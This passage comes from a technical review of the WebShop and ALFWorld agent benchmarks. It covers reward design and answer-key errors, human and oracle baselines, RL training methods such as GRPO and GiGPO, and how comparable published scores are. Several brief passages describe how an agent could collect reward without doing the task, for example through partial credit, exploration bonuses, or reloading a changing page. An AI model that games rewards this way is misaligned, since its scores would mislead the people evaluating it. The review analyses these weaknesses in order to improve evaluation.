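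The log contains a real case with the same arithmetic. A customer wanted cupcake picks for a birthday party, in "pattern 5". The buyer selected pattern 5 on a set of pink and gold Valentine's Day toppers. The purchase had the right option and an acceptable price but only one of the two tags, so it earned 0.75.

### Task score and success rate

Researchers report WebShop results as a task score, which is the average reward multiplied by 100, and a success rate, which is the share of episodes with a reward of exactly 1. The agent doesn't have to find the product the worker saw, because any product that meets all the conditions earns the full reward.

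An agent's task score and success rate can differ widely. Suppose one agent misses a single tag on every sneaker request like the one above. It earns 0.75 each time, for a task score of 75 and a success rate of zero. A second agent gets 60% of its purchases completely right and earns nothing on the others, so its task score is 60 and its success rate is 60%. The first agent has the higher task score, although none of its purchases fully matched the request.

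The table gives both measures for the first agents and for people. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the average reward in failed episodes.

| Buyer | Task score | Success rate | Average reward when failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rule that searches for the whole request and buys the first result | 45.6 | 9.6% | 0.40 |
| agent trained by imitation | 59.9 | 29.1% | 0.43 |
| agent trained by imitation, then RL | 62.4 | 28.7% | 0.47 |
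| average human workers | 75.5 | 50.0% | 0.51 |
| human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% | 0.56 |

Even the simple rule, which never selects a size or colour, scores 0.40 on average when it fails, so an agent can get much of a low task score with little skill.

The two agents also rank differently on the two measures. RL, which trained the agent to raise its average reward, increased the task score by 2.5 points, but the success rate fell slightly, by an amount too small to mean much. After RL, the agent took about half as many steps and looked at fewer products. Its scores rose for tags, product type and price, but fell from 45.2 to 38.9 for options.

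### The factor for the wrong kind of product

Without r<sub>type</sub>, an agent could score well by buying an entirely different kind of product. Yao and colleagues point out that butter and plant-based meat may both be "cruelty-free" and "non-GMO" and come in packs of two. The factor compares the purchased product with the one the worker saw, using their categories and the overlap between the nouns in their titles, which ranges from 0 (no nouns in common) to 1.

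The formula in the appendix to the WebShop paper sets the factor as follows:

- 0 if the titles have no nouns in common
- 0.1 if the overlap is below 0.1
- 0.5 if the overlap is above 0.2 and both the broad and the narrow category match
- 1 in all other cases

The third line must be a mistake. If the agent buys the same product that the worker saw, the titles overlap completely and both categories match, so the factor would be 0.5. Even a perfect purchase would then get at most half the reward, and the success rates in the same paper would be impossible.

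For each purchase, the program's log lists the title overlap, the type factor, whether the categories matched, and whether the "query" matched. The query is probably the sub-category name that Yao and colleagues used to find the product on Amazon.

| Customer wanted | Buyer chose | Category match | Query match | Title overlap | Type factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| men's lounge pants | men's lounge pants | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1 |
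| fresh breath toothpaste | whitening toothpaste with breath strips | yes | no | 0.18 | 1 |
| freeze-dried banana chips | baked fruit snacks | no | no | 0.27 | 1 |
| popcorn salt | a bag of popcorn | no | no | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| plug-and-play computer electronics | an audio amplifier board | no | no | 0 | 0 |

These cases fit a more sensible rule, in which the factor is 1 if the category matches, the query matches, or the titles overlap by more than 0.2, and 0.5 only if none of these is true. The conditions in the printed third line seem to be reversed.

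The 0.1 factor also appears to be in use. Yang describes a worker who had to find a lead-free birthday cake candle in a jar, bought a birthday candle in a tin, and received a reward of 0.03. The formula gives that reward for meeting one of three conditions with a factor of 0.1.

In practice, a purchase can get full marks for type without being quite what the customer asked for. The fruit snacks did, though they were the wrong product, and so did a set that included two chairs, bought for a customer who wanted a wooden dining table.

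### How people did

Yao and colleagues had people shop in WebShop to find out how hard the task is. They recruited 13 workers who averaged more than 0.75 on five practice requests, and classed the seven best as experts. Workers were paid 70 cents per episode. Eight of the 13, including five experts, then took part in the test on 500 requests.

The best worker succeeded on 69.5% of requests and the worst on 10%. Some failures came from impatience. In four actions, one worker searched for a stained glass wall lamp with a bronze finish, opened a likely match, selected an option and bought the lamp, which met only one of the three conditions.

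Experts were more willing than the agents to keep looking. They visited an average of 11.3 pages per episode, and 114 in one case, while the agent trained with RL averaged 4.5. The experts were also much better at selecting options, the part of the task where the agents were weakest.

Experts succeeded 59.6% of the time, which is low for people who know how to shop online. They may have missed suitable products, or bought suitable ones that the program scored as failures.

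### A shopper that knows the answer key

To separate searching from choosing, Yao and colleagues built an oracle, a program that can see information hidden from the agent. It runs one search query, goes through all 50 results, tries every combination of options and buys whatever earns the highest reward. This takes hundreds or thousands of steps per request. The researchers gave it four kinds of query.

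| Query | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| the whole request | 94.9 | 85.4% |
| a query from the imitation-trained search model | 94.5 | 84.2% |
| the human expert's first query | 94.5 | 85.6% |
| the human expert's last query | 95.5 | 87.8% |

The query makes little difference here, with less than four points between the best and worst, while perfect choosing raises the experts' success rate from 59.6% to 87.8%. In most episodes, then, the search results already included a product that would earn the full reward, and a buyer who fell short had usually failed to recognize it or selected the wrong options.

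In the first row, the oracle succeeds on 85.4% of searches that paste in the whole request, although in the earlier search test such searches missed the worker's product more than half the time. If the test requests are typical, at least a third of all requests have some other product in the results that earns full marks, so an agent can often do so without finding the original product.

Yang's thesis also contains a second, much lower set of oracle results, from 52.6% to 61.0%. Yang describes the program there as trying "all available options" in more than a hundred steps, whereas in the published paper it tries all combinations. The lower results probably come from an earlier oracle that could not set several options together, such as a size and a colour, as many requests require.

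A perfect agent could in principle exceed all of these numbers and reach 100%, because the product that the worker saw always meets every condition. The oracle searches only once, while an agent can search as often as its step limit allows. In November 2026, Du and colleagues reported a rate of 82.6% for an agent, well above the human experts' 59.6%, although a fair comparison would need the same catalogue and requests.

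An agent can have a higher success rate than an expert without being a better shopper. By training on thousands of scored purchases, it can learn which phrases in a description tend to go with a tag. A person with only a few practice rounds has to rely on ordinary judgment, which sometimes disagrees with the tags used for scoring.

### How often the answer key is wrong

Yao and colleagues checked the reward against human judgment. They rescored the purchases from 100 average-worker episodes and 100 expert episodes by hand, without looking at the original rewards. They used the same formula but accepted synonyms and similar wording, such as "easy carry" for "lightweight".

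| Shoppers | Automatic task score | Task score by hand | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workers | 74.9 | 76.3 | 0.86 |
| Experts | 81.5 | 89.9 | 0.77 |

The program scored average workers nearly correctly but scored experts 8.4 points too low, almost half of the 18.5 points they had seemed to lose. The errors mainly affect careful shoppers, who more often find a product that suits the customer but lacks the exact tag. Agents may run into the same problem more often as they improve. The check compared average scores, not success rates, so we can't tell from it how many of the experts' failures were really successes.

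The log has examples of such errors. One customer asked for kosher sea salt. The buyer chose a product with "Kosher Sea Salt" in its title but got no credit for the tag and earned 0.5. Another customer wanted an easily assembled table in honey pine for under $390. The buyer found a table set for $389.99 with "(Honey Pine)" in the title, but the page had no colour button, so the option didn't count. The tag didn't count either, and the reward was 0.33.

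Yang attributes the problem to exact matching, but in the log the program appears to accept some inexact matches for options. A customer asked for black flats in size "9 wide". The buyer selected "aa03-black" and "9" on what seems to be a different product from the worker's, and got full credit for both options.

In 2022 WebShop's makers proposed a corrected reward in *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*. It accepts synonyms and similar words, and it searches the whole product text for a tag or option that is missing from its usual place. With this reward, the experts' score rose from 81.5 to 87.7, close to the 89.9 they received when scored by hand. Yang reports that, in 200 episodes, the new reward never scored a purchase higher than the human judges did. It still failed to match "three" with "3", and it could treat blue the colour and blue the mood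 as the same.

The hand scoring and the corrected reward were both designed to find missing credit, and they are less suited to finding undeserved credit because they start from the same ticked boxes. In one logged purchase, the customer asked for a large summer blouse with an "o neck" and short sleeves. The buyer chose a top with "V Neck" in its title and earned a reward of 1. Presumably nobody had ticked a box for the neckline, in which case a human judge using the same formula would also have given the blouse full marks.

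### What the reward leaves out

WebShop's reward depends only on the product's tags, options, price and type. For price, all that matters is whether it is above or below the limit. If the limit is $90, a $30 sneaker and an identical one for $89 earn the same reward, so an agent has no reason to look for the cheaper one.

Product quality doesn't affect the reward either. A well-made lamp and one that breaks in a week earn the same reward if their sellers describe them in the same words. The tags used in scoring rely on sellers' descriptions, and nobody has tested whether a shoe tagged as waterproof actually keeps water out.

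Yang asked 75 people to complete a WebShop task and say what useful information was missing. They mentioned customer ratings and reviews 53 times, similar products 41 times and answers to common questions 37 times. The WebShop team then added a reviews tab to the product page. The original reward formula has no term for reviews, so an agent can still earn a reward of 1 if it ignores many complaints about a product.

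## How agents are trained in the two environments

Reinforcement learning worked badly in both environments until researchers could start from a language model that already writes sensible commands. Today's methods run such a model on the same task several times and compare the results.

### Why RL failed in ALFWorld in 2020

Shridhar and colleagues first tried rewarding their agent only when it completed a goal. Its chance of randomly producing a valid command of ten tokens, or word fragments, was 7 in 10<sup>44</sup>, like picking the right entry from a list of 20,700 ten times in a row. The agent needed a series of valid commands to earn a reward, so it hardly ever earned one.

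Shridhar and colleagues tried two ways of narrowing the agent's choice of commands, but neither helped. Giving the agent a list of valid commands led to overfitting, and filling in command templates with every possible object and receptacle produced thousands of candidates at some steps. They turned to imitation learning instead.

### An expert that corrects the agent

In ALFWorld, a scripted expert corrects the agent as it plays, using a 2011 method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The program stores each situation the agent reaches together with the expert's command for it. After every five steps of play, it draws 64 of these stored examples and trains the agent to make the expert's commands more likely. The expert helps with all of the play at first, but its share falls to 1% over 50,000 episodes, so the agent increasingly has to deal with the results of its own choices.

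For example, if the agent goes to the microwave before it has found an apple, the expert's next command shows how to recover from the mistake and becomes part of the training data.

The benefit of DAgger in unseen rooms varied by task. It raised the success rate from 33% to 76% on Cool & Place and from 30% to 70% on Heat & Place. On Clean & Place, the agent trained on fixed recordings did better, with a success rate of 42% against 26% for DAgger, a difference of about five games.

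DAgger also needs an expert that can supply the right move in every situation. Such an expert is fairly easy to script for ALFWorld's text games. In the 3-D version, scripted experts often fail because objects do not fit or the physics behaves unpredictably.

### Imitation followed by RL in WebShop

WebShop had no scripted expert, so Yao and colleagues trained the agent on their recordings of human shoppers. The agent used two language models. One learned from 1,421 human queries to write search queries, and the other learned from 9,558 human clicks to choose buttons. While shopping, the agent picked buttons at random according to their probabilities, because always picking the most likely button could leave it going back and forth between two pages.

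They then trained the button model further with RL. They left the query model unchanged and had it offer ten queries to choose from, because earlier work suggested that RL can make a model's language drift away from normal usage. For each choice a<sub>t</sub> on a page o<sub>t</sub>, training reduced the quantity

−(R<sub>t</sub> − V(o<sub>t</sub>)) × log π(a<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>t</sub>)

Here R<sub>t</sub> is the discounted reward the agent earned from step t on, V(o<sub>t</sub>) is its estimate of what it would earn from that page, and π(a<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>t</sub>) is the probability it gave to the choice. Training makes the choice more likely if the episode turned out better than the estimate, which makes the bracket positive, and less likely if it turned out worse. The bracketed value is an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action did than the average.

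RL raised the task score slightly but not the success rate, and it halved the length of episodes. Yao and colleagues describe the resulting agent as greedier and less inclined to explore. WebShop's partial credit may explain this, since an agent that has found a nearly right product gains little by looking further.

Pretraining the language model mattered far more than RL did. When Yao and colleagues replaced the pretrained model that chooses which button to click with one that started from random values, the imitation-trained agent's success rate fell by nearly two-thirds. But pretraining alone was not enough, since the agent that skipped imitation also started from a pretrained model and did worse than the rule of buying the first search result.

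### Prompting without training

Prompting methods such as ReAct leave the model unchanged. Reflexion, from 2023, keeps ReAct's written thoughts and adds a memory of failed attempts. After each failure, the model writes down what went wrong, and the note goes into the prompt for its next attempt.

Feng and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 14.8% of ALFWorld tasks with a plain prompt, 31.2% with ReAct and 42.7% with Reflexion. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* that such methods depend on how well a model judges its own work, which small models do poorly. A prompt also cannot change how strongly the model favours certain actions, whereas RL can.

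### Comparing eight attempts at one task

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used RL method, trains a second network to estimate how much reward the agent will earn from each situation. This network, called a critic, takes up memory and needs training of its own. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from 2024, does without it. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and the average of their rewards replaces the critic's estimate. The advantage of attempt i is

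A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R<sub>i</sub> is its total reward, and the mean and standard deviation (std) cover all the attempts in the group. The table shows what this gives for a group of eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Successes | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
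| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Training then makes every token the agent wrote in a successful attempt more likely, and every token in a failed attempt less likely, in proportion to the advantage. For each action, it tries to increase

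min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The "clip" function keeps ρ within a narrow band. If ε is 0.2, for example, the agent gains nothing from making a good action more than 20% likelier in one update. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the original.

When all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. This happens often early in training. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solves 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks without training, so if all tasks were equally hard, all eight attempts would fail in 72% of groups. The 7-billion-parameter model solves 14.8% without training, which would give 28%. Since some tasks are harder than others, the real shares are probably higher.

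GRPO also gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. If an agent repeats a failed command ten times and then completes the task, training reinforces the repeated commands as much as the useful ones.

### How GiGPO gives credit to single steps

Feng and colleagues designed Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) to tell useful actions from wasted ones. It uses the fact that eight attempts at the same task often pass through the same situations. If the agent reaches the same page of search results in two attempts and clicks on a different product each time, the outcomes are evidence about which click was better. The method has five steps.

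1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task, all from an identical starting state.
2. Each attempt gets an episode advantage, as in GRPO:
 A<sup>E</sup> = (R − mean of R over the eight attempts) / F
3. The program finds every state that occurs more than once, within one attempt or across several, and puts the actions taken there into a group.
4. Each action gets a discounted return, which counts later rewards for less, and a step advantage that compares it with the other actions in its group:
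 R<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + γr<sub>t+1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>r<sub>t+2</sub> + …
 A<sup>S</sup> = (R<sub>t</sub> − mean of the returns in the group) / F
5. The two advantages are added, A = A<sup>E</sup> + ωA<sup>S</sup>, and training proceeds as in GRPO. Feng and colleagues set the weight ω to 1.

F is either the standard deviation, as in GRPO, or simply 1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very hard and very easy tasks. A single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for a success in an evenly split group. With F = 1, the two values are much closer, at 0.875 and 0.5.

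### One results page, visited three times

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with two attempts at a WebShop task. In the first attempt, the agent opens the second product on a results page, finds it is wrong, goes back, opens the first product and buys it successfully. In the second attempt, the agent reaches the same results page, goes to the next page and never finds a suitable product. Across the two attempts, the agent therefore visits the same results page three times and takes a different action each time.

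Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.95. The reward comes one step after the agent opens the right product, so that click has a return of 0.95. It comes three steps after the agent opens the wrong product, so the return for that click is 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or 0.857. The mean of the three returns is 0.602. With F = 1, the advantages are as follows.

| Action on the results page | Return | Step advantage | Episode advantage | Total |
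|---|---|---|---|---|
| open the first product (right) | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.50 | +0.85 |
| open the second product (wrong) | 0.857 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| turn to the next page | 0 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −1.10 |

GRPO would give both clicks in the successful attempt the same advantage of +0.50. GiGPO ranks them correctly, but the wrong click still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it. The gap between the two clicks is small because a mistake that adds two steps lowers the return by only about 10%. GiGPO therefore needs many comparisons to distinguish a slightly wasteful action from a good one, although it quickly distinguishes both from an action that tends to lead to failure.

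### What GiGPO achieved

Feng and colleagues trained each agent for 150 updates. Each update used 16 tasks with eight attempts per task, for a total of 19,200 episodes. They limited WebShop episodes to 15 steps. In both environments they used the common reward scheme of 10 for success and 0 for failure, with a small penalty for invalid actions. This removes partial credit in WebShop, so a nearly right purchase earns the same as a wrong one.

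The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three random seeds for the RL methods.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain prompt | 4.1 | 5.2 | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| ReAct | 12.8 | 11.3 | 31.2 | 19.5 |
| Reflexion | 21.8 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 28.8 |
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, F = standard deviation | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
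| GiGPO, F = 1 | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

All the RL methods did far better than prompting. GRPO beat PPO with the smaller model but not with the larger one, where its main advantage is that it needs no critic. GiGPO beat both throughout. With the larger model, its lead over GRPO was greatest on the harder ALFWorld tasks. On Pick Two & Place, GRPO's success rate was 64.7%, while GiGPO's was 79.2% or 85.2%, depending on F. Overall, F made little difference.

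Feng and colleagues also trained the smaller model with each of the two advantages removed in turn. Success fell substantially on every kind of task without the episode advantage, while removing the step advantage lowered it most on Cool & Place, Pick Two & Place and WebShop, where a single wrong decision can do more damage.

The extra calculation took 0.54 seconds per update, about 0.15% of the 363 seconds that everything else took. The paper reports "< 0.002%", which does not match its own timings.

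### How often states repeat

GiGPO groups actions taken in the same state and compares them, which is possible only when a state recurs. In ALFWorld, over 65% of distinct states recurred. After ten updates, more than a fifth of the groups contained at least ten actions, often because the agent was going in circles or repeating invalid commands. By update 140, most groups contained six to eight actions, which suggests that all eight attempts were following much the same route.

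Early in training, much of the method's information therefore comes from the agent's repeated mistakes. Once all eight attempts succeed by the same route, comparing them provides little information.

### Learning when every attempt fails

Step advantages do not help when all eight attempts fail, because every return is then zero. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a simple model to show how long this can last in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*. If a task takes eight correct actions in a row, and the agent picks each one with a probability of one in four, it would need about 8,200 groups of eight attempts, on average, to see its first success.

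One remedy is to discard such groups and run new attempts until the results differ, but this takes a lot of computing. Yang and colleagues instead look for differences among the failures. Their method, CovGPO, counts the steps in each failed attempt that led to an observation the agent had not yet seen in that attempt, and divides by the number of steps:

P = steps that led to a new observation / all steps

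Suppose an agent fails two attempts of 50 steps each. In the first, it sees something new 30 times, so P is 0.6. In the second, it mostly repeats itself and sees something new five times, so P is 0.1. CovGPO converts these scores into advantages as GRPO does with rewards, then multiplies them by 0.3 to keep them small. If these were the only two attempts in the group, their advantages would be +0.3 and −0.3. If any attempt in a group earns a reward, CovGPO uses the normal advantages instead.

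Adding this to GiGPO raised the smaller model's success rate from 86.7% to 92.2% in ALFWorld and from 65.0% to 72.4% in WebShop. The larger model gained less, going from 90.8% to 92.5% in ALFWorld and from 72.8% to 76.2% in WebShop. That fits the explanation, since a stronger model has fewer groups in which every attempt fails.

Restricting the score to failed groups matters because a short, efficient success may involve fewer new observations than a long, aimless failure. When Yang and colleagues used the score with GRPO on all groups, the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld was 68.3%, compared with 72.8% with GRPO alone.

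Seeing more of the house does not mean an agent is closer to finishing. Yang and colleagues took 246 pairs of failed attempts and let each attempt continue for 25 more steps. The attempts with more new observations succeeded 11 times (4.47%), and the others 8 times (3.25%). The score seems to help by making the agent try different things, which raises its chance of succeeding in later attempts.

Yang and colleagues call 0.3 a robust default for the weight of the score, but with a weight of 0.5 the ALFWorld success rate was 78.3%, lower than with GiGPO alone.

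### A penalty for seeing the same thing again

Dupty and colleagues penalize their agent whenever an observation repeats one from earlier in the same episode. The penalty is one-fortieth of the reward for success. They avoid giving a bonus for new observations because an agent could collect bonuses by wandering around instead of doing the task.

The penalty suits ALFWorld because the environment answers every failed command with "Nothing happens". The first failure in an episode adds no penalty, but each later one does because it produces the same reply, whatever the command was. For example, an agent that keeps trying to pick things up with a full hand loses reward on every attempt after the first failure in the episode.

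To test the idea, Dupty and colleagues trained two agents with PPO for 100 updates, changing only whether the penalty was applied. They ran both agents on 128 episodes in seen rooms and 128 in unseen rooms.

| Measure | Seen, no penalty | Seen, penalty | Unseen, no penalty | Unseen, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| steps that repeat an observation | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| episodes in which the agent sees the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
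| failed commands after the first, per episode | 9.87 | 4.65 | 10.12 | 5.09 |

The agent with the penalty also completed more tasks in both sets of rooms. This is good evidence that the penalty reduces wasted steps and helps the agent find things.

After 300 updates, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 94.0% in ALFWorld and 78.3% in WebShop. Feng and colleagues trained their PPO and GiGPO agents for only 150 updates, so some of the improvement over their results may come from the longer training. This seems especially likely in WebShop, where 40.8% of the new agent's steps were still repetitive, only slightly less than the 43.3% for a GiGPO agent that Dupty and colleagues trained for comparison. In ALFWorld the share fell from 45.3% to 11.5%. In WebShop the penalty also applies to useful steps, because comparing products carefully requires returning to the results page.

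### When the same page calls for different actions

GiGPO compares actions that agents take in the same state, but different states can look the same. Suppose an agent arrives at an open fridge with empty hands in one attempt and with a hot apple in another. The reply lists the same contents both times, but the agent should keep searching if its hands are empty and put the apple down if it is holding one. If GiGPO puts these steps in one group, it compares actions taken in different states.

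*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* deals with this by also comparing the states that came just before. Its method, HGPO, groups steps that have the same current state, then forms a smaller group in which the previous state matches too, and so on for as many past steps as the prompt contains. It calculates an advantage in each group and takes a weighted average. With two past steps in the prompt, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, from the loosest match to the closest.

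Comparisons are fairer within the smaller groups, whose steps share more history, but fewer steps belong to them. In ALFWorld, 97% of steps share their current state with another step, 52% also share the two states before it, and 19% share the four states before it. In WebShop, the shares are 92%, 44% and 9%. The method keeps the looser groups as well because an agent trained only on steps with exactly matching histories failed to learn.

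The paper compares HGPO with its own new runs of GiGPO.

| Model and past steps in prompt | ALFWorld, GiGPO | ALFWorld, HGPO | WebShop, GiGPO | WebShop, HGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, two steps | 90.2 | 92.8 | 66.5 | 71.5 |
| 1.5B, four steps | 93.3 | 94.9 | 73.2 | 78.1 |
| 7B, two steps | 93.3 | 95.4 | 77.6 | 78.5 |
| 7B, four steps | 95.6 | 96.0 | 77.8 | 79.3 |

HGPO helps the smaller model noticeably and the larger one only slightly. Giving the smaller model four past steps instead of two raised GiGPO's WebShop result from 66.5% to 73.2%, a larger gain than switching to HGPO gave. But in 2022, Yao and colleagues found that adding past steps to their agent's input lowered its task score from 59.9 to 57.3. A language model apparently makes better use of the extra text than their agent did.

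The HGPO experiments also cast doubt on Feng and colleagues' finding that GiGPO did much worse without the episode advantage. With step advantages alone, the smaller model reached 90.9% in ALFWorld and 73.2% in WebShop, at least as good as full GiGPO in the same setting. Adding an episode advantage to HGPO lowered the ALFWorld result from 92.8% to 88.2% but raised the WebShop result from 71.5% to 76.8%. The effect of the episode advantage therefore seems to depend on the environment and the details of the training.

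### Starting near the end of the task

Du and colleagues make success less rare by starting the agent near the end of a known solution to each training task, perhaps with the hot apple already in its hand. When the agent reliably finishes from there, they move the starting point a few steps earlier, and they repeat this until it can solve most tasks from the beginning. In a second stage, the agent always starts at the beginning and explores more freely, so that it also learns to handle situations that don't occur in the solutions.

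They also split each attempt into two parts and judge each part separately. The agent runs the first part eight times from the same starting point, and the program records where each run ends. From each different endpoint, the agent then tries twice to finish the task. The endpoint's value is the share of those tries that succeed.

Suppose six of the eight first parts lead to endpoint X, where one of the two finishing attempts succeeds, and the other two lead to endpoint Y, where both succeed. X then has a value of 0.5 and Y a value of 1, and the average over the eight first parts is 0.625. First parts that lead to Y get an advantage of +0.375, and those that lead to X get −0.125. The two finishing attempts from X get +1 and −1, while those from Y get zero because they did equally well. The agent learns separately how to reach a good position and what to do once it is there.

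An experiment in WebShop with the smaller model shows what each part adds.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| moving the start backward only | 68.8% |
| adding the second stage | 74.7% |
| adding separate advantages in the first stage | 76.6% |
| adding separate advantages in both stages | 80.2% |

With the larger model, the full method produced the 96.1% and 82.6% success rates quoted earlier. But unlike GRPO and GiGPO, it needs a successful solution for each training task. Training can also get stuck, because both kinds of advantage are zero if every attempt to finish fails.

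### What these methods need from a simulator

All the group methods depend on the identical restarts a simulator provides. Du and colleagues' method needs more control, because it restarts the agent in the middle of a task and then again from each new endpoint. The researchers list the need for reliable restarts as a limitation.

Most of the methods also need to recognize when the agent has returned to an earlier state. ALFWorld builds its replies from fixed templates, and WebShop shows the same page after the same clicks, so a program can check whether two texts are identical. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail in more complex environments, where small differences or noise would hide a repeated state. If no state repeated, GiGPO would have no step advantages and would work like GRPO. They suggest matching states that are similar but not identical, but left this for later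 work.

Text that changes could do more harm to methods that count new observations. If a product page showed a different advertisement on each visit, CovGPO would count every visit as new, and an agent that repeatedly reloaded the page would appear to be exploring well. Dupty and colleagues' penalty would stop working on such a page, because no observation would repeat exactly.

A different approach is to train the agent against a language model that imitates the environment. The model predicts the reply to each command, so no one has to write the rules by hand. In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues proposed learning such models from play, to build text versions of new settings that have no formal description. Restarting would be easy, since the model only needs the same text again. But the model might word the same situation differently each time, and exact matching would then fail. It could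 also accept a command that the real environment would reject, and RL would then reinforce the error.

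## Why published scores differ and what they can be compared with

Feng and colleagues reported in 2025 that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained with GRPO, reached a success rate of 56.8% in WebShop. In 2026, Huo, Xing and colleagues listed 71.4% for the same model and method in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*. The 14.6-point gap is larger than GiGPO's lead over GRPO in the 2025 paper. Both numbers may be accurate, because papers differ in their step limits, software and test episodes. Many also copy older scores instead of rerunning the older methods.

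### Same environments, different set-ups

The table compares five papers that train the same Qwen2.5 models. All five stop an ALFWorld episode after 50 steps, while ModelScope's framework stops one after 30.

| Paper | WebShop step limit | Past steps in the prompt | ALFWorld success rates | Stated number of ALFWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (GiGPO) | 15 | 2 | one overall rate | 4,639 |
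| *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (HGPO) | 30, or 15 in older runs | 2 or 4 | seen and unseen | 4,639 |
| *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (ProGPO) | 30 | 2 | one overall rate | none |
| *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (G2PO) | 15 | a fixed number | one overall rate | none |
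| Huo and colleagues (EFCA) | 30 | 2 | one overall rate | 3,827 |

The smaller task count, 3,827, is the sum of ALFWorld's 3,553 training games, 140 seen tests and 134 unseen tests. The larger count, 4,639, includes 812 more tasks, and neither paper that uses it explains where they come from. Both papers used the same training program, verl-agent, so the second paper probably copied the number from the first.

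An overall success rate doesn't show which test set was used. The HGPO paper, which shares two authors with the GiGPO paper, repeats several of the 2025 scores in its column for seen tasks, so those scores almost certainly come from familiar rooms. The distinction can matter, since Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro succeeds on 60.3% of seen tasks and 50.5% of unseen ones in the same table.

The GiGPO, HGPO and G2PO papers print the same prompt, which lists the valid actions at every step, so their scores are not comparable with those of an agent that has to work out the valid commands itself.

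### Which shop, and whose requests?

Several of the papers describe WebShop as having over 1.1 million products. Yao and colleagues built a shop of that size, but a training run can load fewer products, and the example in WebShop's code loads 1,000.

A sample prompt from Feng and colleagues hints that they used a reduced catalogue. The agent searched for men's tuxedo shirts, but only two of the ten products on the first page have "tuxedo" in their titles. The others include a flamingo T-shirt and a women's pullover. WebShop's search formula gives extra weight to rare words, so a search of over a million products should have put more tuxedo shirts first. This evidence is not conclusive, because the query also contained fabric terms that match ordinary T-shirts. A smaller shop has fewer wrong products competing with the right one, but also fewer substitutes that would earn the full reward.

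The request in the same prompt looks like the output of a program that joined a product's tags and options, rather than the writing of one of the workers who wrote WebShop's 12,087 requests. It lists several tags in a row, then "with color: heather grey, and fit type: youth, and size: 3t", then a price limit. If the other requests in these runs have the same form, the agent can read the tags almost word for word, whereas human shoppers had to infer them. The human experts' success rate of 59.6% would then be a poor comparison for these agents' scores.

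### How much of a score is luck

A success rate from a limited number of episodes is partly luck. The standard error estimates how far the measured rate typically lies from the true one:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If episodes are independent, a 90% success rate on ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. A 75% success rate on WebShop's 500 test requests has a standard error of 1.9 points. The measured rate falls within about two standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time, so the true rate behind the 90% ALFWorld score could easily be anywhere from 85% to 95%.

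When two methods are compared, chance affects both scores. If each method plays its own random sample, the gap has to reach about 7 points in the ALFWorld case and 5 in the WebShop case for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A smaller gap can be evidence of a real difference if both methods play the same games, because a hard game then lowers both scores. To detect a real difference of 2 points between scores near 90%, researchers would need around 1,800 separate games for each method, 13 times as many as the unseen set contains.

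The HGPO paper uses 512 test episodes, more than three for each game in either ALFWorld set. Repeating the games averages out luck in how the agent plays each one, but it doesn't show how well the agent would play games outside the set.

Most papers give the average and spread of three results. The table gives the standard error of some reported gains, estimated from those spreads, in percentage points.

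| Comparison | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO over GRPO, ALFWorld, 1.5B, in the GiGPO paper | 13.9 | 2.3 |
| HGPO over GiGPO, WebShop, 1.5B, four past steps, in the HGPO paper | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| HGPO over GiGPO, ALFWorld, 7B, four past steps, in the HGPO paper | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| ProGPO over HGPO, ALFWorld, 1.5B, in the ProGPO paper | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| ProGPO over GiGPO, WebShop, 1.5B, in the ProGPO paper | 3.9 | 2.1 |

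With only three results per method, a gain should be at least about 2.8 times its standard error to count as statistically significant by the usual test. GiGPO's gain over GRPO is well above that threshold. HGPO's gain in WebShop is borderline, and the other three gains are too small.

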